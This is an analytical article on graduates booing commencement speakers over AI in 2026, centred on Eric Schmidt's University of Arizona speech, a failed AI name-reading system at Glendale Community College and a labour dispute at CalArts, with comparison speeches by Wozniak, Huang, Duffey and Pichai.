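President Suresh Garimella announced Schmidt as speaker on April 20. Eight days later, student groups sent out a petition asking the university to withdraw the invitation and the honorary degree. They cited a lawsuit that a former girlfriend and business partner had filed against Schmidt in November 2025, alleging sexual assault and harassment. Schmidt denies the allegations, and his attorney, Patricia Glaser, has called them "false and defamatory".

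In March 2026 a Los Angeles judge sent the case to arbitration, a private process without a jury. The plaintiff had argued that a 2022 federal law entitled her to have the case heard in open court. The Arizona Daily Star reported that the judge ruled the law did not apply because she and Schmidt had signed their arbitration agreement after the alleged events. The judge did not decide whether the allegations were true.

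The petition had 850 signatures by May 6 and more than 1,260 by May 13. Staff, faculty and local residents could sign as well as students. The groups behind the campaign included Students for Socialism, the Pride Alliance and the Women and Gender Resource Center. They held a press conference on May 4 and prepared flyers about the lawsuit to hand out at the stadium. On social media they asked people to "turn their backs to the stage," boo, or do both when Schmidt came on, according to the Arizona Daily Star.

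The campaign also complained in the petition that Schmidt's name appears in the government's files on Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender. Appearing in the files is not evidence of wrongdoing. The Daily Wildcat found that the two men had exchanged emails and that Schmidt had received invitations to dinners and parties, but that it was unclear how many he attended. The Star wrote that national reports had found little or no direct contact between them.

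AI was also among the complaints. Audrey Zelinka of Students for Socialism, who was about to receive a master's degree in public health, told the Star that her group already disagreed with Google's AI policies and its work for the US military. She said students and faculty then "looked deeper" and found the lawsuit.

The petitioners also wanted the university to "cut all funding to Schmidt Sciences" (quoted in *University of Arizona students boo Eric Schmidt over AI*, ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). But Schmidt Sciences was helping to pay for the university's work on adaptive optics, the flexible mirrors that will sharpen the new space telescope's images. Ending the partnership would probably have cost the university money.

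The university kept Schmidt as its speaker. Mitch Zak, a spokesman, said it had invited Schmidt "in recognition of his extraordinary leadership and global contributions" in technology and science. Zak mentioned Google's rise and Schmidt's philanthropy, including partnerships that supported work at the university. He did not answer when the Star asked whether the university had considered the lawsuit when choosing Schmidt, or whether it would reply to the students. Francisco Burke, an undergraduate employee of the Women and Gender Resource Center, said administrators had been "radio silent". A spokesperson for Schmidt declined to comment on the demand to cancel his speech.

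### The speech and the boos

The university later published the speech on its commencement page, below Garimella's welcome. The text seems to be an edited transcript rather than Schmidt's prepared script, because it includes several remarks he evidently made to the crowd. Together, the text and the press accounts show fairly well which lines drew boos.

The crowd booed Schmidt before he reached the lectern, according to PC Gamer's *'I understand that fear'* (2026). He began his speech with 1982, the year he finished his doctorate and TIME magazine gave its annual title to the personal computer. He called the computer the first ever Person of the Year, but it was only the first machine to be chosen; TIME had been choosing people since 1927. He said that he and his fellow computer scientists had believed that connecting every human being "would be an unambiguous good", and had thought they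 were adding stones to a "cathedral of knowledge". PC Gamer noted a rumble from the crowd at the cathedral remark, although Schmidt had not yet mentioned AI.

Schmidt, who was running Google when it bought YouTube, then admitted that technology had done harm. He said that tools that connect people also isolate them, and that the platforms that gave everyone a voice had "degraded the public square" and rewarded outrage. After "voice" he added "like you're using now", probably addressing people who were already booing. He said nobody had set out to polarise democracies or unsettle a generation: "That was not our plan, but it happened."

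Schmidt mentioned TIME again to introduce AI, saying that the magazine's choice for 2025 was "the architects of artificial intelligence". Much of the crowd erupted in jeers, according to PC Gamer, and Android Central's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt booed after AI remarks* (2026) also described a loud reaction. The next word in the published text is "Interesting", presumably his response to the noise. The University of Arizona had introduced Schmidt in April as a "leading architect in the era of Artificial Intelligence", so some listeners may have thought he was congratulating himself and his peers.

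Schmidt then described a transformation "larger, faster and more consequential than what came before". He said it would touch "every profession, every classroom, every hospital" and every relationship the graduates had. Boos grew during this list, according to Tribune Chronicle's *Graduates boo pep talks on AI at college commencements* (2026). "I can hear you," Schmidt said. He started to tell them that there was a fear in their generation, stopped because the booing had peaked again, and started over, so the opening words appear twice in the published text.

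Schmidt described a fear that the future "has already been written", that machines were coming, jobs were evaporating, the climate was breaking and politics were fractured. He smiled, held up his hands, said he understood the fear and called it rational. He added that social media amplified it every day because the platforms' algorithms had learned that "fear earns clicks".

Schmidt was not contradicting himself, because a fear can be both rational and amplified. But he had moved from the job market to the graduates' phones, and PC Gamer's writer took him to be dismissing legitimate concerns as "social media brainwashing". He did not return to the disappearing jobs, and his only later remark about finding work was that saying yes "is how you get your first job".

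Schmidt then delivered the lines that most outlets quoted. He said that talking as if somebody had already decided the future meant surrendering "your agency", because people build the future in laboratories, dormitories, startups, classrooms and legislatures. "The question is not whether AI will shape the world. It will," he said, then paused while students booed, according to Fortune (2026). He continued that the question was whether they would help shape AI.

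He urged the graduates to be "in the room where these decisions take place" and to choose freedom, open debate and equality when they got there. By then the crowd was so loud that he had to plead, "If you'd let me make this point, please," according to NTD's *Former Google CEO Gets Booed at Graduation Ceremony Over Remarks About AI* (2026). He then urged them to choose a diversity of perspectives, including that of immigrants, who he said had so often made the country better. In NTD's account, the plea came just before he mentioned immigrants, so the boos were probably not aimed at them.

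Schmidt's best evidence came in the next passage, on science. He said AI had solved the 50-year-old problem of predicting how proteins fold, and that the next antibiotics and cancer treatments would come from such work. Most of the credit belongs to DeepMind, which Google bought while Schmidt was its executive chairman. He also praised the university's astronomers for building a telescope more powerful than Hubble "right now, and in this stadium". The university makes telescope mirrors in a laboratory under the stands. In the published text, he did not mention that his own foundation was backing the telescope.

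According to PC Gamer, the biggest boos of the evening came when Schmidt turned from science to other fields. He told anyone not interested in science that "AI is going to touch everything else as well" and would become part of how people work, whatever path they chose. He said they could build a website overnight, learn any subject from an AI tutor, or assemble "a team of AI agents" to do what they could never do alone. He also said that anyone offered a seat on a rocket ship should not ask which seat, but "just get on."

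Schmidt had used the rocket ship line years earlier. In 2012, Sheryl Sandberg, who was then helping to run Facebook, told Harvard Business School graduates that he had said it to her in 2001, when she was hesitating over a job at Google.

Reporters wrote little about roughly the last two-fifths of the speech. In it, Schmidt told the graduates to say yes to things, build a team, fail quickly and bet on themselves. In the published text, his advice to "find a way to say yes" was about invitations, new cities and ambitious projects, though NTD reported that he was encouraging them to say yes to AI. He said people would still bring judgment, conscience and a sense of "what is worth building" as AI models became more powerful. He singled out one new computer science graduate and promised him a future in which "the builders will always outrun the bystanders". He closed by telling all the graduates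 that "the future is not yet finished" and that it was their turn to shape it.

### Errors and omissions in the accounts

The published text keeps "I can hear you" but leaves out Schmidt's plea to be allowed to finish. An editor may simply have cut an interruption. The university's news story, *Thousands celebrate the newest graduating class at U of A's 162nd Commencement* (2026), covers the speech at some length but does not mention the boos. On the graduates' feelings, it reports only that Schmidt thought it made sense for them to be sceptical, even fearful.

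Some of his wording also varies between versions. The university has "if science is not your passion", while PC Gamer and Gizmodo's *Ex-Google CEO Eric Schmidt Fails to Read Room on AI* have "if you don't care about science", which sounds more dismissive and is probably what he said. The university, PC Gamer and Kotaku have "whether you will help shape" AI, while Fortune, Android Central and Fox Business' *Eric Schmidt met with boos during University of Arizona commencement speech* have "whether you will have shaped" it. These two phrases are easy to confuse over a noisy crowd, and the argument is the same either way.

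Some summaries make a more serious mistake by crediting Schmidt with a warning about losing out to somebody "using AI better than you". The line comes from another speaker's commencement address that spring. It is not in the published text of Schmidt's speech, and although that text omits at least one thing he said, the line is also missing from the long passages that Kotaku, PC Gamer and NTD transcribed.

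Schmidt spoke on Friday, but Kotaku, SiliconANGLE's *Eric Schmidt booed during commencement speech over AI remarks* (2026), IBTimes UK's *Ex-Google CEO Relentlessly Booed by Students Over AI Comments at Arizona Commencement* and Aftermath's *The Kids Are All Right* all dated the speech to Sunday. The Daily Beast's *Ex-Google CEO Booed at Graduation Amid Sex Pest Allegations* dated it to Saturday, and also dated the lawsuit to 2021, four years too early. Presumably the writers saw the clip over the weekend and assumed it was new.

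Nobody seems to have published a count of the graduates who attended. The common figure of 10,000 is the number of degrees the university conferred, and some people who earn a degree skip the ceremony. NTD reported about 9,000 students.

### AI or the lawsuit?

Gizmodo argued that planned booing of a controversial speaker is common and not very newsworthy, but that an "unplanned outcry" against a speaker's words can reveal where public feeling is heading. It treated the booing of Schmidt as unplanned and did not mention the call to boo him. By Gizmodo's test, Arizona is weaker evidence of public feeling about AI than Central Florida or Middle Tennessee State, where no such call preceded the speeches. The Daily Beast, by contrast, led with the allegations and added that the crowd had also booed his remarks on AI. eWEEK's *Eric Schmidt Booed as AI Backlash Hits Graduation Stage* (2026), relying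 on reporting by The Verge, said some graduates were objecting to AI and others to the alleged assault.

The campaign probably explains most of the booing before Schmidt reached the lectern. It came just when the organisers had asked for it, and neither Caulfield nor Borchetta seems to have met anything similar on arrival. Graduates who disliked Google or billionaires could also have joined in.

AI is a better explanation for the later boos than the lawsuit. They rose at the TIME line, at "every profession", at "It will" and at "everything else". If the lawsuit had been the only cause, the boos would probably not have followed the text so closely. Similar remarks at the other two ceremonies also drew boos without a lawsuit.

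The timing of the boos is weaker evidence of who was booing, however. Somebody who came to protest over the lawsuit might also have waited for a pause after an unpopular line. Booing also spreads, because it is easier to join in than to start. If only half of the people who signed the petition had come, the organisers would have had more than 600 supporters there, enough to add noticeably to the booing. Guests needed no tickets, according to the University of Arizona's *Media Advisory* (2026), and the organisers had appealed to everyone attending, so some of those booing may not have been graduates.

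It is especially hard to tell what the crowd was booing when Schmidt asked to be heard. He was talking about open debate and equality, which few students would boo in themselves. The crowd may still have been reacting to "It will", or the protesters may have kept going regardless of what he said.

Individual people also had more than one reason to object. Olivia Malone, a 22-year-old graduate on her way to law school, objected to the speech as an advertisement for AI. She also told the Associated Press that everybody sitting near her had been yelling "Epstein files!" A recording cannot show how many of them would have stayed quiet if Schmidt had not talked about AI, or if a speaker with no lawsuit against him had given the same speech.

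Garimella also talked about AI in his welcome that evening, calling it a "useful tool" that raised questions about what is real, and none of the press accounts mentions any boos for him. Reporters were interested in Schmidt and might have missed some grumbling, but it seems that mentioning AI was not enough by itself to make this crowd boo. Schmidt, by contrast, told the graduates that AI would touch every relationship they had, and people had handed out flyers about him.

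A reasonable guess is that the campaign made the crowd hostile from the start and that Schmidt's remarks on AI set off most of the loudest booing. There is no good way to estimate how much of the booing was due to each, because nobody appears to have surveyed the people in the stadium, and by now their memories would be mixed up with the coverage.

### "The question is not whether"

Schmidt warned the graduates against treating the future as decided, but a few sentences later told them that much of it was. Kotaku thought he had got "halfway to a good point" before doing what he had warned against. The second statement was a polished way of saying that AI will transform work whatever the listener does, so the only choice is to adapt. Borchetta made the same claim more bluntly with "deal with it."

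Schmidt could best reconcile "not whether" with "not yet finished" by saying that AI's arrival is settled but its direction is not. Both phrases were true of electric power in 1930. By the 1920s no American could have stopped electrification, but where the wires went was a political choice. In the mid-1930s about nine in ten city homes had power, against about one in ten farms, because private companies saw little profit in long rural lines. Congress passed the Rural Electrification Act in 1936, and within twenty years nearly every farm had electricity.

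Schmidt's text supports this reading. He included legislatures among the places where people build the future, and he called AI a tool that would "optimize for what we tell it to optimize for". His forecast about AI's arrival was also sound. Kotaku described AI as technology that "barely works", but by May 2026 companies were giving AI agents work that employees had done, and most college students used AI every week. People can reject Schmidt's argument without claiming that AI is a failure.

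The question of "whether" covers many separate decisions. A hospital decides whether to let software read its scans, and a school decides whether to allow chatbots in essays. The Hollywood writers whose strike led to the booing of David Zaslav in 2023 won a contract that autumn under which studios cannot require them to use AI. The contract settled one such question for their profession, though it did not keep AI out of the world. By naming every profession, classroom and relationship, Schmidt left no room for people to refuse AI in any one of them. He could reasonably reply that the writers' contract is exactly what he meant by shaping AI, but then "It will" commits him to much less than his audience heard.

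The claim is also truer of one person than of many. A single graduate who refuses to use AI will not slow it down, so it makes sense for her to plan around its arrival. Ten thousand people acting together as voters, union members or customers have more influence. But if each of them believes that resistance is pointless, none has much reason to join the others, and the prediction helps make itself true. The prediction could still be correct, but listeners have reason to be wary when they hear it from someone who made a fortune in the industry.

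Schmidt said that the well-meaning people who built the internet produced something they neither planned nor wanted. If he is right, direction matters enormously, which helps his argument. But as chief executive of Google, he was more firmly "in the room" than almost anyone, and by his own account that was not enough. He did not explain why a new graduate, probably in a junior job if employed at all, would have more success. He recommended good values but mentioned no law, company policy or past decision that he would change. Cisco Aguilar, Nevada's secretary of state, who received an alumni award at the same ceremony, gave more specific advice, telling the graduates to register and vote.

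Schmidt's speech contradicts itself when he tells the graduates not to ask about their seat on the rocket ship. To help steer AI, people have to ask where it is going, who is in charge and what their own place will be. Gizmodo's writer suspected that the crowd already pictured itself in steerage. The advice made sense for Sandberg in 2001, when a company was offering her a specific job that she could turn down. Many of the graduates in Tucson had no such offer, and Schmidt had just told them that AI would be part of their work whichever path they chose.

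## Boos at Glendale Community College and CalArts

Graduates at two other colleges booed on May 15, almost certainly before Schmidt began speaking in Tucson. Glendale Community College, near Phoenix, held its ceremony that afternoon, and CalArts, north of Los Angeles, was due to start its own at 6 p.m., an hour and a half before Arizona's. Journalists included both in their accounts of the season's boos over AI, although nobody at either ceremony had given a speech praising AI. An AI system had spoiled the graduates' moment on stage in Glendale, while the students' signs at CalArts were about layoffs.

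### How a name-reading system works

Peter Lafford has read names at Arizona State University's graduations for three decades. He used to unroll students' index cards and read out what they had written. An AI copy of his voice has replaced the cards, he said in KJZZ's *He's been an ASU graduation reader for decades* (2026). A company called Tassel had him record about an hour's worth of names, and software from ElevenLabs used the recordings to make the copy. Students listen to their names in advance and either approve the result or ask for another try. If they still dislike it, Lafford records the name himself a couple of weeks before the ceremony.

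Hofstra University in New York uses the same company. Students get three attempts to approve a pronunciation and can then upload their own for a voice artist to imitate, according to The Hofstra Chronicle (2026). The university keeps the approved recordings on a laptop, and at the ceremony each graduate's QR code cues the right one.

These systems use AI only before the ceremony, because the scanner and audio player that run during it need no AI. UM-Dearborn's *The perfect idea to ensure perfect name pronunciations at commencement* (2023) describes a system that also played a recording when a graduate scanned a card, but the students had recorded their own names.

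The AI voice can get a name wrong, as it did when Camryn Bowden, a Hofstra senior, filled in her form. During the ceremony, the scanner can miss a card, the computer can freeze or the sound can fail. If the recordings fall behind the line, each graduate may hear somebody else's name. A human reader is less likely to make that mistake, because the graduate who hands over the card is standing there. Lafford said Tassel recommends having a second computer ready, and the person scanning the cards can read them aloud if both fail.

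Colleges have a good reason to try these systems, since human readers make mistakes too. "You have one opportunity to get this right," said the provost of West Chester University in Pennsylvania, which hired Tassel after complaints about errors at earlier ceremonies, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025).

### What happened in Glendale

Glendale's graduates also carried cards to scan. KYMA reported that the names announced did not appear to match the people crossing the stage. Then the names at the bottom of the screen stopped changing, and the screen to the left of the stage went blank. Grace Reimer, a fine arts associate's degree recipient, crossed the stage under another graduate's name and heard little cheering from what she called "a pretty loud family". Mariah Chavez had finished her courses while caring for a newborn and wanted her five-year-old son to see her graduate. He could not pick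 her out until she was walking back to her seat.

The ceremony stopped nearly an hour in, according to Phoenix New Times. Six minutes later the college's president, Tiffany Hernandez, went to the podium. "We're using a new AI system as our reader," she said with a smile, and the graduates began to boo. "That is a lesson learned for us," she said. She told them they had all still walked across the stage and had a picture taken, and she hoped that would be "the most meaningful" part. The booing continued as she said nobody could walk again because "you've handed over your cards".

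A few minutes later Hernandez changed her mind and let anyone who wanted to cross the stage again and give their name to a person, who read it out. By then some graduates and their families were already leaving. While everyone waited, the vice president of academic affairs had joked that her part of the ceremony did not require AI. Reimer said it really hurt that the people on stage had laughed while they explained the problem.

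The first boos came at the words "AI system", so AI clearly contributed. But the crowd had already sat through the errors and a long pause, and might have booed any explanation. Hernandez then gave the crowd another reason to boo by refusing to let people walk again. The college could have avoided much of the anger by having someone ready with a microphone.

Reports differ widely on how many people the failure affected. Phoenix New Times wrote that about 100 graduates nearly lost their moment and that dozens walked without hearing their names. Other local reporting put the number of skipped or mixed-up names in the hundreds. The Verge's *In desperate times, graduates find hope in humiliating tech CEOs* (2026) reported that the system missed more than half of the names. The counts may differ partly because some included graduates who heard the wrong name, while others included only those whose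 names were never read. The district that runs the college said only that the problem had affected "some graduate names".

Hernandez sent the graduates a letter of apology that did not mention AI. Reimer ran it through a couple of AI detectors, which classified it as AI-written. The college denied that AI had written the letter, and such detectors make too many mistakes for their results to prove much. Reimer and other graduates also noted that their course syllabi had strict rules against using AI, though the district leaves that policy to individual professors.

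The district blamed a "technical issue" and declined to name the company that supplied the system. Lafford thought it was "an AV problem", a fault in the computer, the scanners or the sound, because the names he heard in the recording were pronounced well. His own voice is used in a competing or possibly identical product, and KJZZ disclosed that the same college district holds the station's licence. Still, the frozen names and blank screen fit his explanation. *An AI announcer mispronounced and skipped names during a graduation* (Liszewski, 2026) also reported bad pronunciation, which more likely points to a fault in the voice. The *Community colleges* page of the AI Incident Database, a public log of harms linked to AI, calls it a "purported" AI system.

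### Objections to systems that worked

Some people object to AI name readers even when every name is pronounced correctly. June Prakash, a parent who heads the teachers' union in Arlington, Virginia, told the school board that a name read by someone who has taken the time to learn it "reflects respect and belonging", according to Education Week (2026). One of the district's high schools quickly dropped its plan to use an AI reader for 700 graduates, while schools in Plano, Texas, kept theirs. Plagiarism Today's *AI Ruins Multiple Graduation Ceremonies* mentioned protests at Columbia University, and students at Pace University who had compared their 2025 ceremony to a supermarket self-checkout. In October, *AI reading of graduate names at Oakland University commencement draws pushback* (Shaykhet, 2026) covered a similar complaint in Michigan.

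Lafford did not think a ceremony lost anything without a live reader. A Hofstra administrator said the university had received no negative feedback since first using its system in December 2025, but this is weak evidence that graduates were satisfied, since those who were mildly disappointed may not have written in. Taylor Sanders, who graduated at that ceremony, agreed that correct pronunciation was important but would have liked somebody who had contributed to her education to read her name.

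Graduates could object to this without having an opinion about the job market. A nurse who expects AI to make her work easier could still want a person to say her name at graduation. Caulfield's audience booed a claim about the future, whereas Glendale's graduates had just watched the college use AI to read their names and seen it go wrong. The Glendale boos are therefore evidence that graduates disliked this use of AI, but poor evidence of how graduates feel about predictions of a new industrial revolution.

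### The dispute at CalArts

Ravi Rajan attended the CalArts ceremony as the school's president. The guest speaker was Taylor Mac, a performance artist and playwright. *Taylor Mac Addresses CalArts Class of 2026* (Ziemba, 2026), the school's own write-up of Mac's 15-minute address, mentions no boos for either of them.

Students held signs in front of the lectern as Rajan took the stage, Hyperallergic reported. The signs read "Hold the Admin Accountable", "Save Our Faculty & Staff" and "Listen to your students". Rajan insisted that the day was about the graduates, and the boos grew louder. He said some students had told him that the future felt like something happening to them rather than something they were shaping. Charmaine Jefferson, chair of the board of trustees, then joined him and unsuccessfully asked the students to let him finish.

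Rajan's line about the future is close to what Schmidt told his audience in Tucson the same evening. Rajan may have been leading up to AI, but the booing had started before he said the line.

The signs referred to a dispute more than a year old. In July 2025 the school, facing a projected $15 million deficit, laid off nine administrative employees and eliminated about a dozen vacant posts, according to Hyperallergic's *Facing $15M Budget Deficit, CalArts Lays Off Workers* (2025). Another 32 people had taken voluntary separation or early retirement. Enrolment had dropped from 1,532 in 2019 to roughly 1,200. As recently as April 2024, Rajan had called the school "fiscally sound".

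CalArts (2026) announced further cuts in April, just before graduation, saying it expected not to renew about six to eight faculty members' contracts. On April 30 it was still negotiating the terms with their union. A union organiser said the faculty had shrunk by 30% over two years. The union held a small rally before the ceremony, but the organiser and several students told Hyperallergic that the booing was spontaneous. Matthew LeVeque, a graduate of the music school, said people had booed Rajan because many of them "see him as the source of many of the school's financial issues".

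The Verge, by contrast, said that graduates had booed Rajan "off stage" and that he had faced criticism for eliminating creative programmes and "pushing AI adoption" through partnerships with technology companies. It mentioned him in a passage about students whose intended professions generative AI threatens, and did not mention the layoffs or the signs. Hyperallergic also brought up AI, but noted that the students' signs and chants had not directly addressed it.

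### CalArts and the AI companies

The Verge was right that Rajan's school had embraced AI. In April 2025, CalArts (2025) announced the Chanel Center for Artists and Technology, which has two areas of focus, one being AI and machine learning and the other digital imaging. The Chanel Culture Fund funds the center through a five-year gift, so the main partner is a fashion house, although the plans include links to technology companies. The school's policy statement from that spring encourages "non-punitive, creative experimentation" with AI, and CalArts gives everyone on campus access to Google's Gemini and Adobe's software. *Art schools are being torn apart by AI* (Weatherbed, 2026) quotes a school spokeswoman as saying that students also had opportunities "to work directly" with companies such as Adobe and Google.

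LeVeque called the Chanel centre "widely unpopular". Niq Ducote, a character animation student, organised a petition against it on ethical and environmental grounds. The petition had 486 signatures from students, alumni, faculty and staff when Filmmaker Magazine's *Transformer Model* went to press. Weatherbed reported that early in 2026 somebody altered posters seeking AI artists for a thesis project and put anti-AI flyers around campus.

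Other students were more open to AI. Douglas Goodwin, who teaches a course on AI for animators at CalArts, said about two of his first 16 students found a use for it, as did about a third of the next class. Ranu Mukherjee, dean of the film school, defended the Chanel centre as a place for artists to research what the tools could do rather than train for particular jobs.

The two grievances could easily merge, because a student who watches teachers leave while an AI centre opens may conclude that the school has chosen AI over teachers. That conclusion may be unfair. A college usually cannot spend a gift for one purpose on another, so turning down Chanel's money might not have saved any teachers' jobs.

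Even so, the boos at CalArts seem to have been mainly about the labour dispute, since the students' signs were about staff and administrators. AI probably made Rajan less popular, but he would very likely have had much the same reception if the school had never taken Chanel's money.

### Which boos to count

Students had booed college presidents before the AI boos of May 2026. In May 2025, Columbia students booed their acting president, Claire Shipman, who had let police enter a library during a pro-Palestinian protest, according to KYMA's *Columbia University students boo acting president during commencement speech* (2025). Four days after the CalArts ceremony, graduates of Barnard College in New York booed President Laura Rosenbury. The Barnard Bulletin (2026) called it the third year in a row that graduates had openly shown frustration with administrators. The booing at CalArts has more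 in common with the booing at Columbia and Barnard than with that at Central Florida. A campus AI partnership cannot by itself explain the booing, since so many universities have one.

A better test is whether the graduates would have booed if AI had not been involved. At Central Florida they almost certainly would not have, at least at that point in the speech, while at CalArts they probably would have. Glendale is harder to judge because a malfunction with ordinary recordings would also have ruined people's moment on stage, though the words "AI system" probably made the situation worse.

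Those words were partly Hernandez's choice. Hofstra, whose system seems similar to the others, told students it was using only approved recordings at the ceremony, not AI. West Chester publicly denied ever using AI at a commencement, and later said it had believed a human was making its recordings. If Hernandez had blamed the scanners, the graduates might have been just as upset, but the video would have been much less likely to appear in a national story about AI.

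Journalists also had a reason to group the incidents together. By the following week the boos were a running story, and Glendale was a vivid example. Michigan Public opened its report with Glendale before turning to "other commencement speakers" who had brought up AI, and Axios led with it too. The grouping works as a survey of the ways AI had soured graduation season, but neither Glendale nor CalArts belongs in a count of audiences that rejected a speaker's claims about AI.

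Counting boos can also miss opposition to AI. The Arlington high school dropped its AI reader weeks before graduation, and a school in Salt Lake City did the same after students petitioned. Graduates at those schools had no AI reader to boo, but students and parents there got more of what they wanted than the graduates in Glendale did.

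## How Wozniak, Huang, Duffey and Pichai were received

Four other speeches help show what set off the boos, because each had something in common with the speeches that went badly. Steve Wozniak and Jensen Huang talked about AI and won applause. Chris Duffey drew some boos for a speech that his hosts said was not about AI. Sundar Pichai avoided naming AI, but about 200 graduates still walked out.

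### Wozniak at Grand Valley State

Wozniak spoke to graduates from across Grand Valley State University at three ceremonies in Grand Rapids on May 1 and 2. Those pictured in the university's *Don't throw away your time* (2026) had studied allied health, human resources, sociology and business, among other subjects.

PC Gamer's *Apple legend Steve Wozniak makes history again* (2026) transcribed Wozniak's remarks about AI that Saturday afternoon. He called it "the big term today" and said it would take an hour to discuss fully. "But you all have AI!" he said, then repeated it and explained that he meant "actual intelligence". The audience quickly applauded. He said he had spent his life following people who were trying to make a brain, and the audience laughed when he added that the engineers at one company had finally worked out how, saying, "It takes nine months." He finished by telling the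 graduates that on the day they died they would remember good times with other people, not formulas from class.

Nautilus' *Finally a Commencement Speech That Gets AI Right* (2026) reported applause and cheers for the same line on May 1. The wording in Westfield's *Apple’s Steve Wozniak Cheered for AI Joke During Graduation Speech* (2026) is slightly different again, so Wozniak probably told the joke at more than one ceremony. In that version he also described AI as one of many attempts to build a brain, by duplicating a routine "a trillion times", which was about as close as he came to giving an opinion of the technology.

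Wozniak spoke a week before Caulfield, before the wave of booing began, though PC Gamer later imagined the crowd waiting with "preloaded boos" when he brought up AI. WGVU News' *The Woz at GVSU* (2026), published on May 4, treated his AI joke as one charming moment among several, along with his formula for happiness (smiles minus frowns). PC Gamer and Nautilus held the speech up as a model only after the boos elsewhere. The university's president, Philomena Mantella, also wrote an essay about the speech.

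The applause for Wozniak is weak evidence of what these graduates thought of AI. He had complimented them, made no predictions about their jobs in that passage, and did not ask them to adopt anything, so people could clap whether they loved or hated AI.

### Huang at Carnegie Mellon

Huang is a better test, because he made much the same claims as the speakers who were booed. He spoke at Carnegie Mellon on May 10. *‘Your Career Starts at the Beginning of the AI Revolution’* (Leib, 2026), an account on Nvidia's own blog, quotes him as saying that "every industry will change" and that AI was "creating a new industrial era". Caulfield had drawn boos two days earlier for calling AI the next industrial revolution, but no account of Huang's speech mentions booing.

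Dave Lee's column in The Royal Gazette reported big cheers when Huang said, "AI started right here at Carnegie Mellon." Huang had a good case, since researchers there helped create the Logic Theorist, often called the first AI program, in the 1950s. According to Leib, the crowd also cheered when Huang said scientists and engineers had a "profound responsibility" to advance AI's capabilities and its safety together. Nobody seems to have recorded how the graduates reacted to his remarks about jobs.

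This audience was also not entirely technical. Carnegie Mellon has well-known schools of drama, music and art, and it gave a Broadway producer an honorary degree at the same ceremony. Still, many of the graduates had trained in the field Huang was praising. He had met some of them and watched their robots that morning, according to Carnegie Mellon University (2026).

### Losing a job to someone who uses AI better

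Huang said that a job's tasks differ from its purpose. A radiologist reads scans, but the purpose of the job is to care for patients, so software that reads scans "elevates" the radiologist. He also told the graduates that AI itself would probably not replace them, but that "someone using AI better than you might." Some summaries wrongly attributed this line to Schmidt. Lee quoted it in full, and *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Has a Surprising Message for Graduates* (Shibu, 2026) also reported it, but neither Nvidia's write-up nor the university's includes it.

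Huang was repeating an older idea. The Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz wrote in 2019 that radiologists who use AI would replace those who don't. Huang himself gave graduates in Taipei a similar warning in 2023. Fortune (2023) summarised that speech as saying they were starting their careers at a great time.

Radiology is also the best evidence for the argument. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because software would soon read scans better. Hospitals have since bought much of this software but still struggled to hire enough radiologists. Demand for scans kept growing, and reading them was only part of a radiologist's work. Huang also told the graduates that "we are all standing at the same starting line." That is partly true, and it helps them, since nobody has twenty years of experience with AI agents.

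But the line addresses only who loses a job, not how many people do. Suppose an agency employs ten copywriters and AI lets each of them write twice as much. If clients order no more than before, the agency needs only five, even if all ten become excellent at using AI. If orders double, everyone can stay. Learning to use AI is sensible advice for an individual because it improves that person's chance of keeping a job, but it does nothing about the number of jobs available.

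The advice is also weaker for beginners. Employers often give new staff the routine tasks, and people learn the larger purpose of a job by doing them. If AI takes over those tasks, the "someone using AI better" could be a senior colleague who no longer needs an assistant. Radiologists are also protected by a legal requirement to hold a licence, which copywriters don't have.

Shibu contrasted Huang with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. If Amodei is right, being good with AI will still help, but many skilled people will be competing for the remaining jobs. Huang named electricians, plumbers and ironworkers among those who stood to benefit. That is plausible given how much his customers are building, but few of his listeners had trained for those trades.

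Lisa Su, who runs the rival chip company AMD, disagreed with part of this when she spoke at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on May 28. According to Fortune (2026), she said the world needed not just people who could use powerful tools, but people who "know what to use them for". Her view may prove more accurate as AI agents need less supervision, because the skill to operate them will be easier to acquire.

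### Duffey at Marquette

Marquette announced Duffey on February 23, more than two months before the first boos. More than 200 accounts complained under the university's Instagram post, which used an AI-altered photograph of him, according to Marquette Wire (2026). Students then petitioned for a different speaker.

Marquette Wire, the student newspaper, made the fullest case against him in an editorial, which argued that it was "extremely tone-deaf" to invite someone from an industry expected to take graduates' jobs. Most students could use AI only sparingly in class or not at all, so the editors thought it odd to lecture them on its ethical use on their last day. They also said that data centers' energy and water use conflicted with the university's environmental commitments, which it had based on a letter by Pope Francis. They missed the kind of speaker Marquette had chosen before, such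 as the basketball player Dwyane Wade and the actress Marlee Matlin.

Few of the complaints were about Duffey himself. Elena Metinidis, who covered the story for the paper, told Kokal (2026, *Marquette students are criticizing its choice for a graduation speaker. Why?*) that students "had no idea who Chris Duffey was" before the announcement. They objected to the university giving AI a platform. Four of the eight people she interviewed independently called it "a slap in the face".

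The university answered that Duffey's work on AI fitted its Catholic, Jesuit mission. Its spokesman, Kevin Conway, told Lee that the choice reflected the aim of producing "ethical leaders", and said that the speech was not about AI. The extracts in Marquette University's *Highlights from Marquette’s 2026 Commencement ceremonies* (2026) support his description of the speech, although a university picking highlights after a row would have reason to leave AI out. Duffey recalled in the extracts that the Jesuits emerged in the age of the printing press. He asked how anyone could prepare for a future that "fails to stand still", and answered that the graduates already had, by going to Marquette.

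That is close to Wozniak's compliment, but some graduates still booed Duffey. Lee heard mild booing on the livestream as Duffey began to speak and saw a student give him two thumbs down. Sami Wargo, the digital media graduate, told Hollingsworth and Gecker that she and others around her had booed his message. The ceremony was for 1,842 undergraduates, whose most popular majors were nursing, biomedical sciences, psychology and finance. It is unknown how many of them booed, but the booing was evidently much quieter than at Central Florida.

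### Pichai at Stanford

By June 14, speakers from technology companies knew that talking about AI could get them booed. Pichai joked about this in his speech, which Stanford published as *‘Set your heart ablaze,’ Sundar Pichai tells the Class of 2026* (2026). He said people had been giving him the same advice about "what not to say", and thought it would be hard for him to follow because "it is the last two letters of my last name". He called the topic immaterial and spoke instead about optimism, hard problems and a trip to Las Vegas for which he had skipped class. He mentioned "economic anxiety" and "a rewiring of technology" once, in a list of the world's troubles.

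He had been less guarded in May on the New York Times podcast Hard Fork. When asked how he would handle boos, he said graduates would both drive technological progress and have to deal with its impact.

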